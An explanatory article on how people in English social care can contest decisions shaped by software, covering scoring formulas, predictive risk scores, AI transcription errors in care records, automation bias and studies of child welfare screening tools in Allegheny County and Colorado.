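# Contesting automated decisions in social care: appeal, redress and tracing errors to AI

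## What is an automated decision in social care?

Social care is practical and personal support for disabled, ill or older people, and protection and support for children and families. In England, local councils run most of it. They find out what a person needs, decide whether the law entitles them to help, and pay for some or all of that help. Councils and care companies have kept records on computers for decades, but software now does more of the work that leads to a decision, such as scoring questionnaires and writing up interviews.

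In everyday use, an automated decision is one in which software produces some or all of the result. Lawyers use a narrower term, "solely automated decision", for one with no meaningful human involvement. In England, a social worker or manager normally signs a care decision, so most of the software that councils use does not make solely automated decisions, though it can still change the support a person gets.

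### One request for help

Joan Pritchard, an invented example, is 81 and lives alone. Since a fall in March she cannot get in and out of the bath or stand long enough to cook. Her daughter contacts the council, which counts as a referral. Staff sort referrals into those that need a visit and those that need only advice, and software can already act at this stage. Islington Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026), a procedure for staff, lists chatbots that point people to services, and data analysis that helps to identify risks early. If a chatbot sends Joan's daughter to a charity's website and she gives up, there may be no formal decision for anyone to dispute.

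The care assessment comes next. Under the Care Act 2014, the main statute on adult social care in England, a council must assess any adult who appears to need care and support, whatever their savings. A social worker visits Joan and asks how she washes, eats and gets about, and what she wants from her day. An AI transcription tool on the worker's phone or laptop can record the conversation and draft the write-up.

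The council then applies a national eligibility test. Joan's needs must arise from an impairment or illness. They must leave her unable to achieve at least two of ten listed outcomes, such as eating properly, keeping clean and using her home safely. The effect on her wellbeing must be significant. The regulations define "unable" broadly to include a person who can do the task only with help, in significant pain, at some danger, or very slowly. One sentence in the record about how Joan washes can therefore determine whether she qualifies. Software can turn the answers on a form into a suggested result, or supply the wording the worker reads when applying the test.

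If Joan qualifies, the council draws up a care and support plan with her and sets a personal budget, the sum it expects her care to cost. Many councils first estimate this sum with a scoring formula and use the estimate to guide the plan. A separate means test determines how much of the budget Joan pays. The home care company then writes its own plan for the daily visits, and may use a generative AI tool to draft it. The Department of Health and Social Care's guidance for these companies, *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), acknowledges this use, requires a member of staff to check the plan, and warns that there is limited evidence that AI-written plans are truly personalised.

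The last step is the review, in which the council checks whether the plan still fits. By now Joan may have movement sensors at home. In *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026), a briefing for the Social Care Institute for Excellence, suppliers and council staff said that such data can show when a person has too much support, too little, or support that doesn't fit their routine. They stressed that the aim should be proportionate care, not simply less care. A month of readings from Joan's flat could support adding an evening visit or removing one.

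### Three kinds of system

The scoring formula is a rules-based algorithm, software that turns assessment answers into a result using fixed rules or weights people wrote in advance. Suppose the form gives 0 points to someone who washes alone and 10 to someone who needs hands-on help, with similar scales for other tasks, and the council prices a point at £4 a week. Joan scores 10 for washing, 8 for meals and 6 for moving about the home. Her 24 points come to £96 a week. If the worker had ticked "washes alone", she would have scored 14 points, or £56 a week. Real formulas use answers to more questions, often subtract points for help from relatives, and may use a table of prices instead of a single rate. The same answers always give the same figure. In English law that figure is a starting point, because the final budget must be enough to meet the needs the council has a duty to meet.

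To build a predictive risk score, developers take old records in which the outcome is known, use a statistical program to find which recorded facts went together with it, and apply the pattern to a new person. In logistic regression, a common method, the program gives each fact a weight, adds the weights into a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the weights for Joan's age, earlier fall and medicines add up to −1.5, her score for a fall is about 0.18. In a well-calibrated model, roughly 18 in every 100 people with that score went on to fall within the period studied. Nobody can tell from the score whether Joan will be one of them, and the score is based on what services wrote down, so it leaves out falls that nobody reported. *State of the sector* (2025), from the councils' membership body, the Local Government Association, counts as predictive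 both systems that forecast an outcome for an individual and systems that assign people to a service. The association reports that councils are exploring such analysis to prevent falls and homelessness. In children's services, the predicted event might be a child's removal from home.

Generative AI produces new text. The University of Oxford's *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care* explains that the large language models behind it predict likely next words, without understanding the world those words describe. Swindon Borough Council's *Privacy Notices* describe how Magic Notes, a transcription tool from the social enterprise Beam, works. The worker records the meeting, the tool saves and transcribes the audio, and an OpenAI model then summarises the transcript. At Newcastle City Council, staff can edit the draft transcript and summary before copying them into the case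 system, and the council states that it does not use the output for automated decision-making.

The transcript and the summary can contain different kinds of error. Speech recognition can get a word wrong in the transcript. The language model that writes the summary has to select and rephrase what was said, and Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2025) describe how these "digital scribes" fit a meeting into a standard template. The model can also hallucinate, producing a fluent statement with no basis in its input. Writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, Parker (2026) warns in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the consequences could be serious without proper review.

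### From advice to a binding result

A fall-risk score on a social worker's screen is advice that the worker considers alongside other information. A draft summary has more influence on the decision if the worker usually signs it with light edits, as does a budget calculated by a formula if managers approve it unless somebody argues for more. The system's result is binding when nobody handling the case has an override, the power to replace the result with their own decision. The best-known dispute over a binding result concerns Australia's algorithm for assessing older people's home care.

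Where a tool sits on this range depends more on an organisation's rules and habits than on the technology. The same formula can give an opening estimate in one council and an upper limit in another. Formal responsibility is also a poor guide to where a tool sits. The people who spoke to Lacey worried that AI summaries may shape a practitioner's judgement while the practitioner remains formally accountable. They found the boundaries unclear between what the person said, what the software inferred and what the practitioner concluded.

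Suppose Joan told the social worker she could wash "if my daughter is there", but the record reads "washes independently". In the scoring formula, this is one wrong answer worth 10 points, or £40 a week. Anyone with the completed form and the scoring table can redo the sum. If the answers are right but the weights are unfair, redoing the sum won't help, and Joan has to challenge a rule that applies to everybody.

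The same mistake is much harder to trace in a risk score. Washing may be one of dozens of inputs, and correcting it might move the score from 0.16 to 0.18 or leave it unchanged. Joan also cannot prove the score wrong from her own experience, because a score of 0.18 is consistent with her either falling or not falling. Showing that the model predicts poorly requires data on many people's outcomes, which the council or the developer holds.

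An error in a generated summary is written in plain English, and Joan is the best witness to what she said. But she has to see the record first, and her case is stronger if the audio or transcript survives. Some of Lacey's contributors thought fuller records could help to resolve such disputes. Once the error is on file under the social worker's name, it also looks like the social worker's own observation.

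Once an error is found, somebody must have the power to act on it. If the tool is advisory, a social worker who agrees with Joan can disregard its output immediately. If it is binding, the same worker can correct a wrong answer and run the calculation again, but cannot depart from a result that follows correctly from a bad rule. However, an advisory tool can make it harder to complain, because the council can reply that a professional weighed all the evidence, and Joan then has to show that the software affected the decision.

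A complaint is a request for the council or care provider to look into what went wrong and put it right. If that fails, an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates public bodies, may recommend a remedy. An appeal on the merits goes to an independent body that can replace the decision with a better one. In a judicial review, a court checks whether the council decided lawfully, but does not normally reassess how much care Joan needs. Redress is whatever puts the wrong right. For Joan, that means a corrected record and the missing £40 a week, perhaps with back payment and an apology.

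### How widely councils use these tools

The most recent detailed figures cover children's services. *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (Local Government Association, 2026) reports a survey, open from 13 November to 14 December 2025, to which 110 of 151 English authorities replied. Of these, 79 per cent said their children's services used AI. Among those users, 95 per cent had Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant, and 53 per cent had Magic Notes, or roughly four in ten of all the authorities that replied. Only 4 per cent had an AI strategy specific to children's services, though 74 per cent had guidance for staff. The survey counted robotic process automation separately, as rules-based software and not AI. It was used by 16 per cent, for tasks such as data entry and moving information between systems, so this figure does not show how many councils set budgets by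 formula.

The figures for adult services are older and less precise. Only a third of councils answered the Local Government Association's general survey between December 2024 and February 2025, too few to represent the rest. Among those using or exploring AI, 44 per cent were doing so in adult health and social care and 31 per cent in children's services. Generative AI was far more common than predictive AI, at 83 per cent against 20 per cent across all council functions. "Exploring" may mean little more than meeting a supplier, so these figures are upper limits on actual use. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a firmer count from Ada Lovelace Institute research, which found 85 local authorities using AI transcription in social care.

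Individual workers' use is also growing. In a 2025 poll, 30 per cent of 861 practitioners said they used AI in their daily work, up from 21 per cent of 713 in September 2024, according to Community Care's *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds*. Care providers' use is harder to measure. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026) found that 43 per cent of 1,085 respondents used sensor monitoring in February and March 2025, but the questionnaire had no category for generative AI. As late as March 2026, the government said in *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026) that it had limited information on how the technology was used in practice.

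Much of the case for transcription tools is that they save time, and officials often quote figures from one small pilot. From April to July 2024, 19 social workers and a support officer in Swindon used Magic Notes in 184 meetings. Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024) reported that time spent on paperwork fell by 63 per cent, write-ups fell from four hours to an hour and a half, and the average assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 35. *Magic Notes for adult social care*, a case study from the public-sector IT society Socitm, says the council produced the evaluation itself from baseline time studies and staff surveys. The vendor's page, Beam's *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers*, calls the evaluation independent. When ministers issued new non-statutory guidance on 20 November 2026,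 the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) repeated the Swindon figures but gave the average conversation as 30 minutes instead of 35.

The Swindon announcement has no figures on whether the records were accurate, whether eligibility decisions or budgets changed, or whether people ended up with the right care. The shorter conversation is the oddest item to list as a plain gain, because someone like Joan needs that conversation to explain about her daughter and the bath. It may have lost only the pauses for note-taking, but the published results don't rule out that it lost more. The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* case study records that the council's evaluation of the same tool found limitations for people with low verbal skills.

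In April, *AI in Local Government* (Fenning, 2026) reported on 101 case studies of AI in councils. It found efficiency gains from note-taking tools, but little robust quantitative evidence of their impact and no evidence of an effect on job numbers. By November, Worcestershire County Council was consulting on removing 22 full-time equivalent posts in children's and adult social care, with Beam's tool taking on administrative work (Eichler, 2026, *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*). The council's deputy leader said the tool would improve accuracy as well as productivity, while the union Unison called the posts critical to safeguarding.

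## How does an AI error enter a care record, and why is it hard to trace?

When a social worker uses an AI transcription tool, the care record starts as audio, then becomes a transcript, a draft summary under template headings, and finally the version the worker edits and signs. Colleagues then quote the signed record when they decide on eligibility, a budget or a later change. An error can enter at any of these stages, and each stage works from the previous one's output.

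### From the conversation to the draft

Some errors start with the recording. In CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a 2026 webinar from a Scottish centre for children's care, Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that the tools produce poor results in hospital wards and in homes where relatives talk over each other. He also described how some social workers dictate their notes to the tool in the car when a person does not want to be recorded. If Joan's social worker did that, the audio would contain the worker's memory of what Joan said about washing, and any mistake in that memory would be in the audio before the software processed it.

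Developers usually report the accuracy of speech recognition as a word error rate. They compare the machine's transcript with a careful human one, count the wrong, missing and added words, and divide by the length of the human version:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the human transcript

The best speech recognition systems on a public leaderboard have an average word error rate of about 4.4 per cent, according to Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition*. At 150 words a minute, a 35-minute assessment contains about 5,250 words, so even that rate leaves some 230 errors. Many will be harmless, but the formula gives them all the same weight. In "I was at home", dropping "at" and inserting "not" each count as one error in four words, or 25 per cent, though only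 the second reverses the meaning. Transcribing "can't" as "can" in "I can't wash on my own" also reverses the meaning with a single error.

Harrington and colleagues then ran a version of OpenAI's Whisper, adapted to reduce hallucinations, on five-minute extracts of conversation from 13 men aged 19 to 29 in Bradford and Leicester. Each man wore a microphone in a quiet room, yet errors made up about 10 per cent of the transcripts. Substitutions were the most common error, and most of them changed the meaning. For example, "any sort of music or radio" became "any sort of music already". The linguists could not make out the words in 69 places. The software supplied words in 57 of those places and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. All the men were much younger than Joan, so the error rate for a care assessment could be quite different.

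Speech recognition can also add words that nobody spoke, often during pauses or background noise. Fortune (2024) reported that researchers had found Whisper adding a killing, a racial description and a non-existent drug to people's speech. They judged nearly 40 per cent of the hallucinations harmful or concerning.

The summary leaves out most of the conversation by design, so its typical error is omission. Joan's answer that she can wash "if my daughter is there" becomes wrong if the summary drops the condition, even though every remaining word is hers. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example close to social care, in which a draft left out a discussion of home safety and a recommendation of assisted living.

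A summary can also attribute a real statement to the wrong person. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), an analysis of feedback from users in health care, lists confusion between what patients and their caregivers said. Joan's daughter might say that her mother is managing well, perhaps to spare Joan's feelings, and the record might then give this as Joan's own account.

Other errors record an inference as a fact. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 simulated medical consultations through three commercial products. Two of the products recorded physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call, the doctor said that an examination was impossible, but the note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash. The patient had presumably described it, but a later reader would think that the doctor had seen it. The equivalent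 for Joan would be a sentence implying that the social worker watched her get out of the bath.

AI errors are harder to spot in care records because these records are supposed to contain interpretation. Suppose Joan says, "My daughter helps me in the bath." The software might add that she has reliable family support, and the social worker might conclude that she needs no paid help with washing. A polished paragraph can combine all three without showing the source of each. Lacey reported this problem for the Social Care Institute for Excellence in August 2026, after discussions with four suppliers and two sector organisations and a session attended by 54 people, mostly from councils. Participants distinguished AI transcription from AI interpretation, and said that practitioners understood AI interpretation poorly. They asked how a record should show that AI had helped with the drafting while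 a practitioner made the final judgement. The briefing is anonymous and is not presented as formal research. It is good evidence that people in the field have this problem, but it does not show how many records are affected.

The template also determines what stays in the record. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that Magic Notes includes talk about the weather and football when staff choose the general meeting template, but omits it from the same conversation when they choose the formal supervision template. That is an improvement when the small talk is irrelevant. But Joan may mention that she has stopped going to church because she worries about smelling, and a template built around physical tasks may have no obvious place to record that.

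Finally, the tone can change while the facts stay the same. One social worker told the Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers that the tool's language about children was "horrific", and spent a lot of time rewriting it. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025), which discusses a study of 30,000 summaries of real case notes, warns that errors may be less apparent in summaries than in transcripts. Social Work Today reports that some models play down women's needs when they summarise care records. A social worker who reads one summary at a time is unlikely to notice this pattern, because each summary may look reasonable on its own.

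### What social workers catch

The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2026 study, the subject of Parker's article *Scribe and prejudice?*, gives the fullest account of these errors in real care records. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation concerned with people's legal rights to care, the researchers conducted 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were managers and experts from industry and universities.

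Almost all the social workers liked the AI tools. One said that AI had halved their workload, another had stopped working at weekends, and some thought the drafts preserved things they would otherwise have forgotten. But even the most enthusiastic users had found errors. In the most serious example, a draft indicated that a person had suicidal thoughts when they had never mentioned any. The social worker removed this, and Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes their worry about what might have happened "if I hadn't checked that and it had gone into the case note". Another interviewee knew of children's files that contained wrong names, or a passage about somebody's cat, because a colleague had not proofread the draft properly.

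Social workers checked AI drafts in very different ways. Some compared the draft line by line with what they remembered and saved no time. Others read it for two minutes, looked for glaring errors and pasted it into the council's system. Councils and suppliers both relied on this check, but nobody had settled what it should involve. Some councils barred AI transcription tools from statutory assessments, decisions about mental capacity and safeguarding, while others allowed them there if the worker reviewed the output and the person agreed. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that social workers still assumed full responsibility for the record, although they disagreed about how reliable the tools were and how much oversight the tools needed.

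A careful reader can still miss errors. A wrong sentence may be fluent and plausible, and an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice. Harrington and colleagues also describe priming, in which people who have seen a transcript tend to hear its words when they listen to unclear audio. Some reviewers check only the summary and never go back to the transcript. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, may weaken the check further.

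The interviews cannot show how often errors occur. Nobody told the researchers that an error had slipped past their own checks, though some had seen errors in colleagues' records. Even an honest social worker can't report an error they didn't notice. The researchers also did not compare AI drafts with handwritten notes of the same meetings. They interviewed only professionals, so they have no account from a person like Joan who opened their file and found a mistake. Councils were better placed to measure error rates, but their evaluations mostly counted hours saved.

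### How often drafts are wrong

The measured error rates come from medicine, where similar tools, called AI scribes, write up appointments. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, 31 physicians in California volunteered to use one in July and August 2024 and checked 356 of their own drafts. They found omissions in 18 per cent, hallucinations in 11.5 per cent, and real information that was misattributed or did not belong in 9.3 per cent. About 5 per cent of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. The supplier also had editing data on 960 notes. The doctors had left 143 of these unchanged, though some were no doubt fine as they were. The average share of words that each doctor changed ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent, which suggests that editing habits differed as much among these doctors as among the social workers.

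Ontario's results were worse. When the province was choosing AI scribes for its doctors, it had each supplier process the same two simulated consultations. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the evaluators' comments on the 20 approved products. Nine had invented information, 12 had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 had missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. A minister replied that the errors occurred in testing, not in appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. However, the errors did not stop the products from being approved. Accuracy made up only 4 per cent of the total score, and a product could score zero for it and still pass.

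Fox and colleagues found at least one confirmed error in 31.3 per cent of 565 notes. They used AI models to search for errors and then to reject any finding that could reasonably be disputed. Two clinicians checked samples and upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors. However, the results depended on the standard of proof in the models' instructions. With the same model and evidence, a strict standard confirmed 9.3 per cent of suspected errors and a lenient one confirmed 79 per cent. The share of sampled notes counted as containing an error ranged from 28 to 97 per cent, depending on the standard.

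A council that quotes a low error rate should therefore say what it counted as an error. Joan could face the same question in a single dispute. She would call "washes independently" false, but a manager might call it a fair summary because she washes herself while her daughter stands by. The eligibility test treats a person who needs that help as unable to do the task.

None of these studies tested a social care assessment, which is often longer than a medical appointment and depends more on how a person describes their daily life. But the studies show that errors are common enough in drafts to make the human check very important.

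### After the signature

After editing the text, the social worker copies it into the council's case system under their own name. A reader may then be unable to tell which sentences the software wrote or which of those the worker changed.

The earlier versions may soon be deleted. Dumfries and Galloway has told Beam, the supplier of Magic Notes, to delete transcripts within 90 days, and staff can ask for deletion sooner. There is a good privacy argument for this, since people discuss their bodies, money and families in these meetings. But care plans often go a year between reviews. If Joan's council had the same rule and she first noticed the error at an annual review, the transcript would have been deleted about nine months earlier.

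A colleague copies the erroneous phrase "washes independently" into the eligibility decision, the support plan repeats it, and the home care company uses the plan to brief its staff. A year later, the reviewing social worker finds the same statement in several documents and takes this as confirmation, though it all comes from one draft. Correcting the original will not correct the copies, particularly any that another organisation holds. If staff then ask an AI tool to summarise the file, the repeated error may look like one of the best-established facts about the person.

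### Did AI make the difference?

Attribution means establishing that a particular system caused, or contributed to, a particular error. Joan's case raises three questions: whether the social worker used AI, whether the AI introduced the error, and whether the error changed the decision. Councils and complainants can easily misunderstand each other if they treat these as a single question, because proving one does not prove the next.

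The useful evidence on whether AI was used is a note of Joan's consent, the council's privacy notice, the supplier's log of recordings, and the case system's log of when a block of text arrived. Joan may remember a phone on the table, but she may have had no real chance to take in what it was for. Bruff said that conversations about consent worked badly in a crisis, and that it was unclear what meaningful consent looked like for people with cognitive difficulties. At office meetings in Dumfries and Galloway, staff tell people that they are using the tool but do not ask for consent. Some social workers also use tools outside any official scheme, such as a general office assistant licensed for the whole council, and the official tool's logs would not show those cases.

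Writing style is an unreliable clue to whether AI wrote a record. CASCAIDr says AI-generated language is instantly recognisable because it is so formal. But Morgan wants managers to ensure that records don't look AI-written, and tells staff to rewrite drafts in their own style. This is sensible advice for making records personal, but it removes one of the few signs an outsider could notice. Public registers and labels on AI-generated text would help, but a register of a council's tools cannot show whether anyone used one in Joan's case.

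**Did it introduce the error?** The best method is to line up the versions and find where the wrong words first appear.

| The error first appears in | Likely source |
|---|---|
| The audio | The speaker, an interpreter, or a worker dictating from memory |
| The transcript | Speech recognition |
| The unedited draft | The summarising model or the template |
| The signed record | The social worker's own edit |

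If the council kept only the signed record, all four remain possible. Even a full set of versions can show that an error had more than one cause. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested what two products did with 20 mistakes by a human interpreter in simulated appointments. One product carried 11 of the mistakes into its notes, and the other carried 12. Of the ten mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, the first product carried over eight and the second all ten. The interpreter made these errors, and the software turned them into tidy written statements.

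Running the tool again is a poor substitute for the missing draft, because a language model can word its output differently each time and suppliers update their products. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three products they tested, so they could only date their notes. A council that reran Joan's recording a year later might get a correct summary and learn nothing about the original.

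A person might also have made the same mistake. Social workers forget things, mishear and write up visits late, and Parker accepts that a tool used well may produce notes as good as a stretched social worker's, or better. Direct comparisons have had mixed results. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* assessed 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments and scored the AI versions higher overall, at 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6, though slightly lower on accuracy. A larger comparison cited by Fox and colleagues tested 11 products against 18 human note-takers, and the humans did better on every measure.

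Another study they cite, by a supplier, found hallucinations in 31 per cent of AI notes and 20 per cent of notes that doctors wrote themselves. If both figures are right, for every 31 faulty AI notes, doctors would have written about 20 faulty notes from the same number of appointments. The tool therefore produces more faulty notes on average, but Joan cannot tell from the average whether hers is one of the extra errors. She needs evidence about her own record. Tracing the cause does not decide whether the council is legally responsible for the error even if a tired human might have made it.

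A recording, if it still exists, can put Joan in a stronger position than she had before AI. With handwritten notes, the social worker decides what to write down, and a later dispute sets one person's memory against another's file. A recording preserves the question as well as the answer. Morgan pointed out that staff can ask the tool for everything a named person said on a subject and get their actual words from the transcript, which few note-takers could provide. The audio is better evidence than the transcript, which may contain the disputed mishearing. Whoever reviews the recording should listen to it before reading the transcript, because reading first can prime them to hear what the transcript says. If the worker dictated notes in the car, the recording will contain only the worker's account of the conversation, not Joan's own words.

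**Did the error change the decision?** Answering this requires the eligibility reasoning, the budget calculation, any notes from the manager or panel that approved it, and a fresh decision using the correct information. Joan also has difficulty with meals and with moving safely about her home. If the council accepts both, she meets the requirement of two outcomes without counting washing, so the error would leave her eligible but cost her £40 a week under the scoring formula. A neighbour whose only difficulties were with meals and washing could lose the entitlement entirely because of the words "washes independently".

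## Why do professionals defer to an algorithm?

Joan's social worker heard her say that she could wash "if my daughter is there", but signed a record that says "washes independently". The worker may have been tired or rushed, or trusted the draft more than their own memory. The last of these is automation bias, which takes two forms. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output although other evidence contradicts it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The worker would make an omission error if a tool rated Joan's risk of falling as low and they saw a bruise on her arm but did not ask about it.

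The idea of automation bias comes largely from aviation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives the example of pilots who relied on cockpit alerts instead of looking for information themselves. Reducing one type of error can increase another. A common remedy for commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, is to have the system withhold a prediction when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this helped on balance but led people to miss more real problems (false negatives).

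### Bias, reliance and compliance

Following a tool is often sensible. Suppose a tool sorts 90 of every 100 referrals correctly and a social worker without it sorts 80. A worker who always follows the tool makes 10 mistakes instead of 20. Following it is automation bias only where the worker had good evidence against the output. To measure its effect, researchers need to compare decisions on the same cases with and without the output:

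effect of a wrong output = share of wrong decisions with it − share of wrong decisions without it

If half of social workers miss Joan's need for help after reading a faulty draft, and a fifth miss it when they write their own notes, the draft increases the share who miss it by 30 percentage points.

A worker can also follow an output they don't believe. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), originally a Council of Europe report, describes people who "rubber stamp" a result because they lack the time, context or skills to judge it, and others who follow the computer to limit their own responsibility. This kind of compliance needs a different remedy from excessive trust. Training in a tool's weaknesses may help a worker who trusts it too much, but it will do little for one who has ten minutes per case or whose manager counts overrides. The distinction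 could matter to Joan because a target or a warning about overrides may exist in writing, while misplaced trust is usually undocumented.

### What experiments have found

Three Dutch experiments tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from an expert. The 605 participants in the first experiment did not defer more to the algorithm, and neither did the 904 in the second. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. This tendency to follow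 advice that matches one's existing beliefs about a group is called selective adherence.

Neither pattern appeared in the third experiment, which used 1,345 civil servants. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used a risk-scoring algorithm to select people for checks. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no results from civil servants before the scandal, so officials may have differed from the public regardless of it. None of the three experiments shows how much people defer to any confident advice. If participants followed a wrong algorithm and a wrong expert equally often, the comparison would show no automation bias, even though the advice had misled them.

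In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition. Adding explanations did not affect their trust. Officers who respond this way will reject some bad advice, but also good advice that could have corrected a prejudice. Similarly, a social worker who already thinks Joan is coping well is the least likely to question "washes independently".

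The choice of participants considerably affects whether a study finds automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk for tasks such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and other studies of that type found much weaker evidence of bias. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how readily a social worker accepts an algorithm's error about someone they have met, although social workers with heavy caseloads also have a reason to finish quickly.

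### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The best-studied case in social care is a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to "screen in", meaning a caseworker investigates the family. The law requires an investigation for some reports, such as those of sexual abuse, and lets staff decide on the rest. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which produces a predictive risk score.

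The first version used county records about everyone connected with the report, including past child welfare contact, criminal history, mental health care and use of public assistance. One model estimated how likely another report was within two years if the county did not investigate. A second estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. The software converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest score across both models and all the children in the report, so one child's score could represent a whole family. A foster care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in", though a supervisor could override it and record the reasons.

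The hotline worker and the supervisor saw the score, but the caseworker who went to the family's home did not. Published accounts differ on when the score entered the decision. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes hotline workers making their recommendation before running the tool. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes the score as one of the things workers used to make the recommendation. The order matters because a worker who commits to a view first can compare the score with it.

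For more than a year after the launch, a software fault caused some database queries to return zero when the family did have a record. As a result, staff unknowingly saw wrong scores for some families. It would have been unethical to show staff wrong scores about real children on purpose, but the fault let researchers study what happened when they saw them. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did on 11,802 reports.

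Hotline staff did not follow the screen blindly, since families with the same displayed score had different chances of an investigation. Where the display showed 11 to 15 but the correct score was higher, staff sent almost 60 per cent of cases for investigation, compared with about 30 per cent of the others in that range. The caseworkers who visited these families then opened a case for more than half of the under-scored group and 15 per cent of the rest. Those caseworkers had not seen the score, so their decisions are good evidence that the hotline staff had spotted real problems.

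Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They were clearly less likely to investigate over-scored families than correctly scored ones only when the scores were in the top range. They screened in 66 per cent of cases marked mandatory, and 57 per cent of those the software had marked by mistake. Staff would have investigated some of the wrongly marked families anyway, as the overall screen-in rate was about 45 per cent, so not all of these investigations were commission errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not observe the same families without the mandatory label, so the number of investigations it caused is unknown. They also treated the corrected score as the right answer, although even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child.

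Unlike many users of care software, staff had heard the allegation and could open the original records, which still showed the family's history correctly when the score did not. Joan's social worker has similar first-hand knowledge from meeting her. A manager who approves Joan's budget from the signed record has neither that knowledge nor access to the original records.

**Race and the score.** Cheng and colleagues asked whether staff made the tool's racial disparities better or worse. They compared actual decisions with an imaginary policy of investigating every family with a score of 15 or more. The county later supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations. These are the corrected figures:

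| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff kept most of the score's disparity out of their decisions. The gap was 7.8 points before the county had a tool, however, so this does not show that staff and the algorithm together made screening much fairer. The score-only policy would also have led to investigations of more children of both races. In their first analysis, Cheng and colleagues tried other cut-offs and found that the score alone produced a wider gap than staff decisions at each one, though a cut-off of 15 gave nearly the widest gap.

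A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were more accurate. In the first analysis, the score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff, and in the second it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues drew no clear conclusion about which was better.

Interviews with staff help explain why they disagreed with the score. They thought it was too high for families who had used many public services, and too low for families who could pay for private therapy that left no county record. One report about a family whose child was already in custody received the maximum score of 20. The hotline worker wanted to screen it out because an investigation could do nothing for the child. Several workers said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported, while others said they did not look at race at all.

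### A randomised trial in Colorado

Allegheny's staff could resist a bad score, but this does not show that the scores improved their decisions. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested this in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. A similar tool gave 4,681 children a score from 1 to 20 for their risk of entering foster care within two years. The trial randomised whether the teams handling each family could see the score. About 170 social workers took part in these teams, which usually had five members. They consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available.

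Children in the group with visible scores later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average change that was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). When the teams could see the scores, they investigated different families, but not more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Their meeting notes suggest that, with the score available, they could discuss what had changed at home instead of searching through old records.

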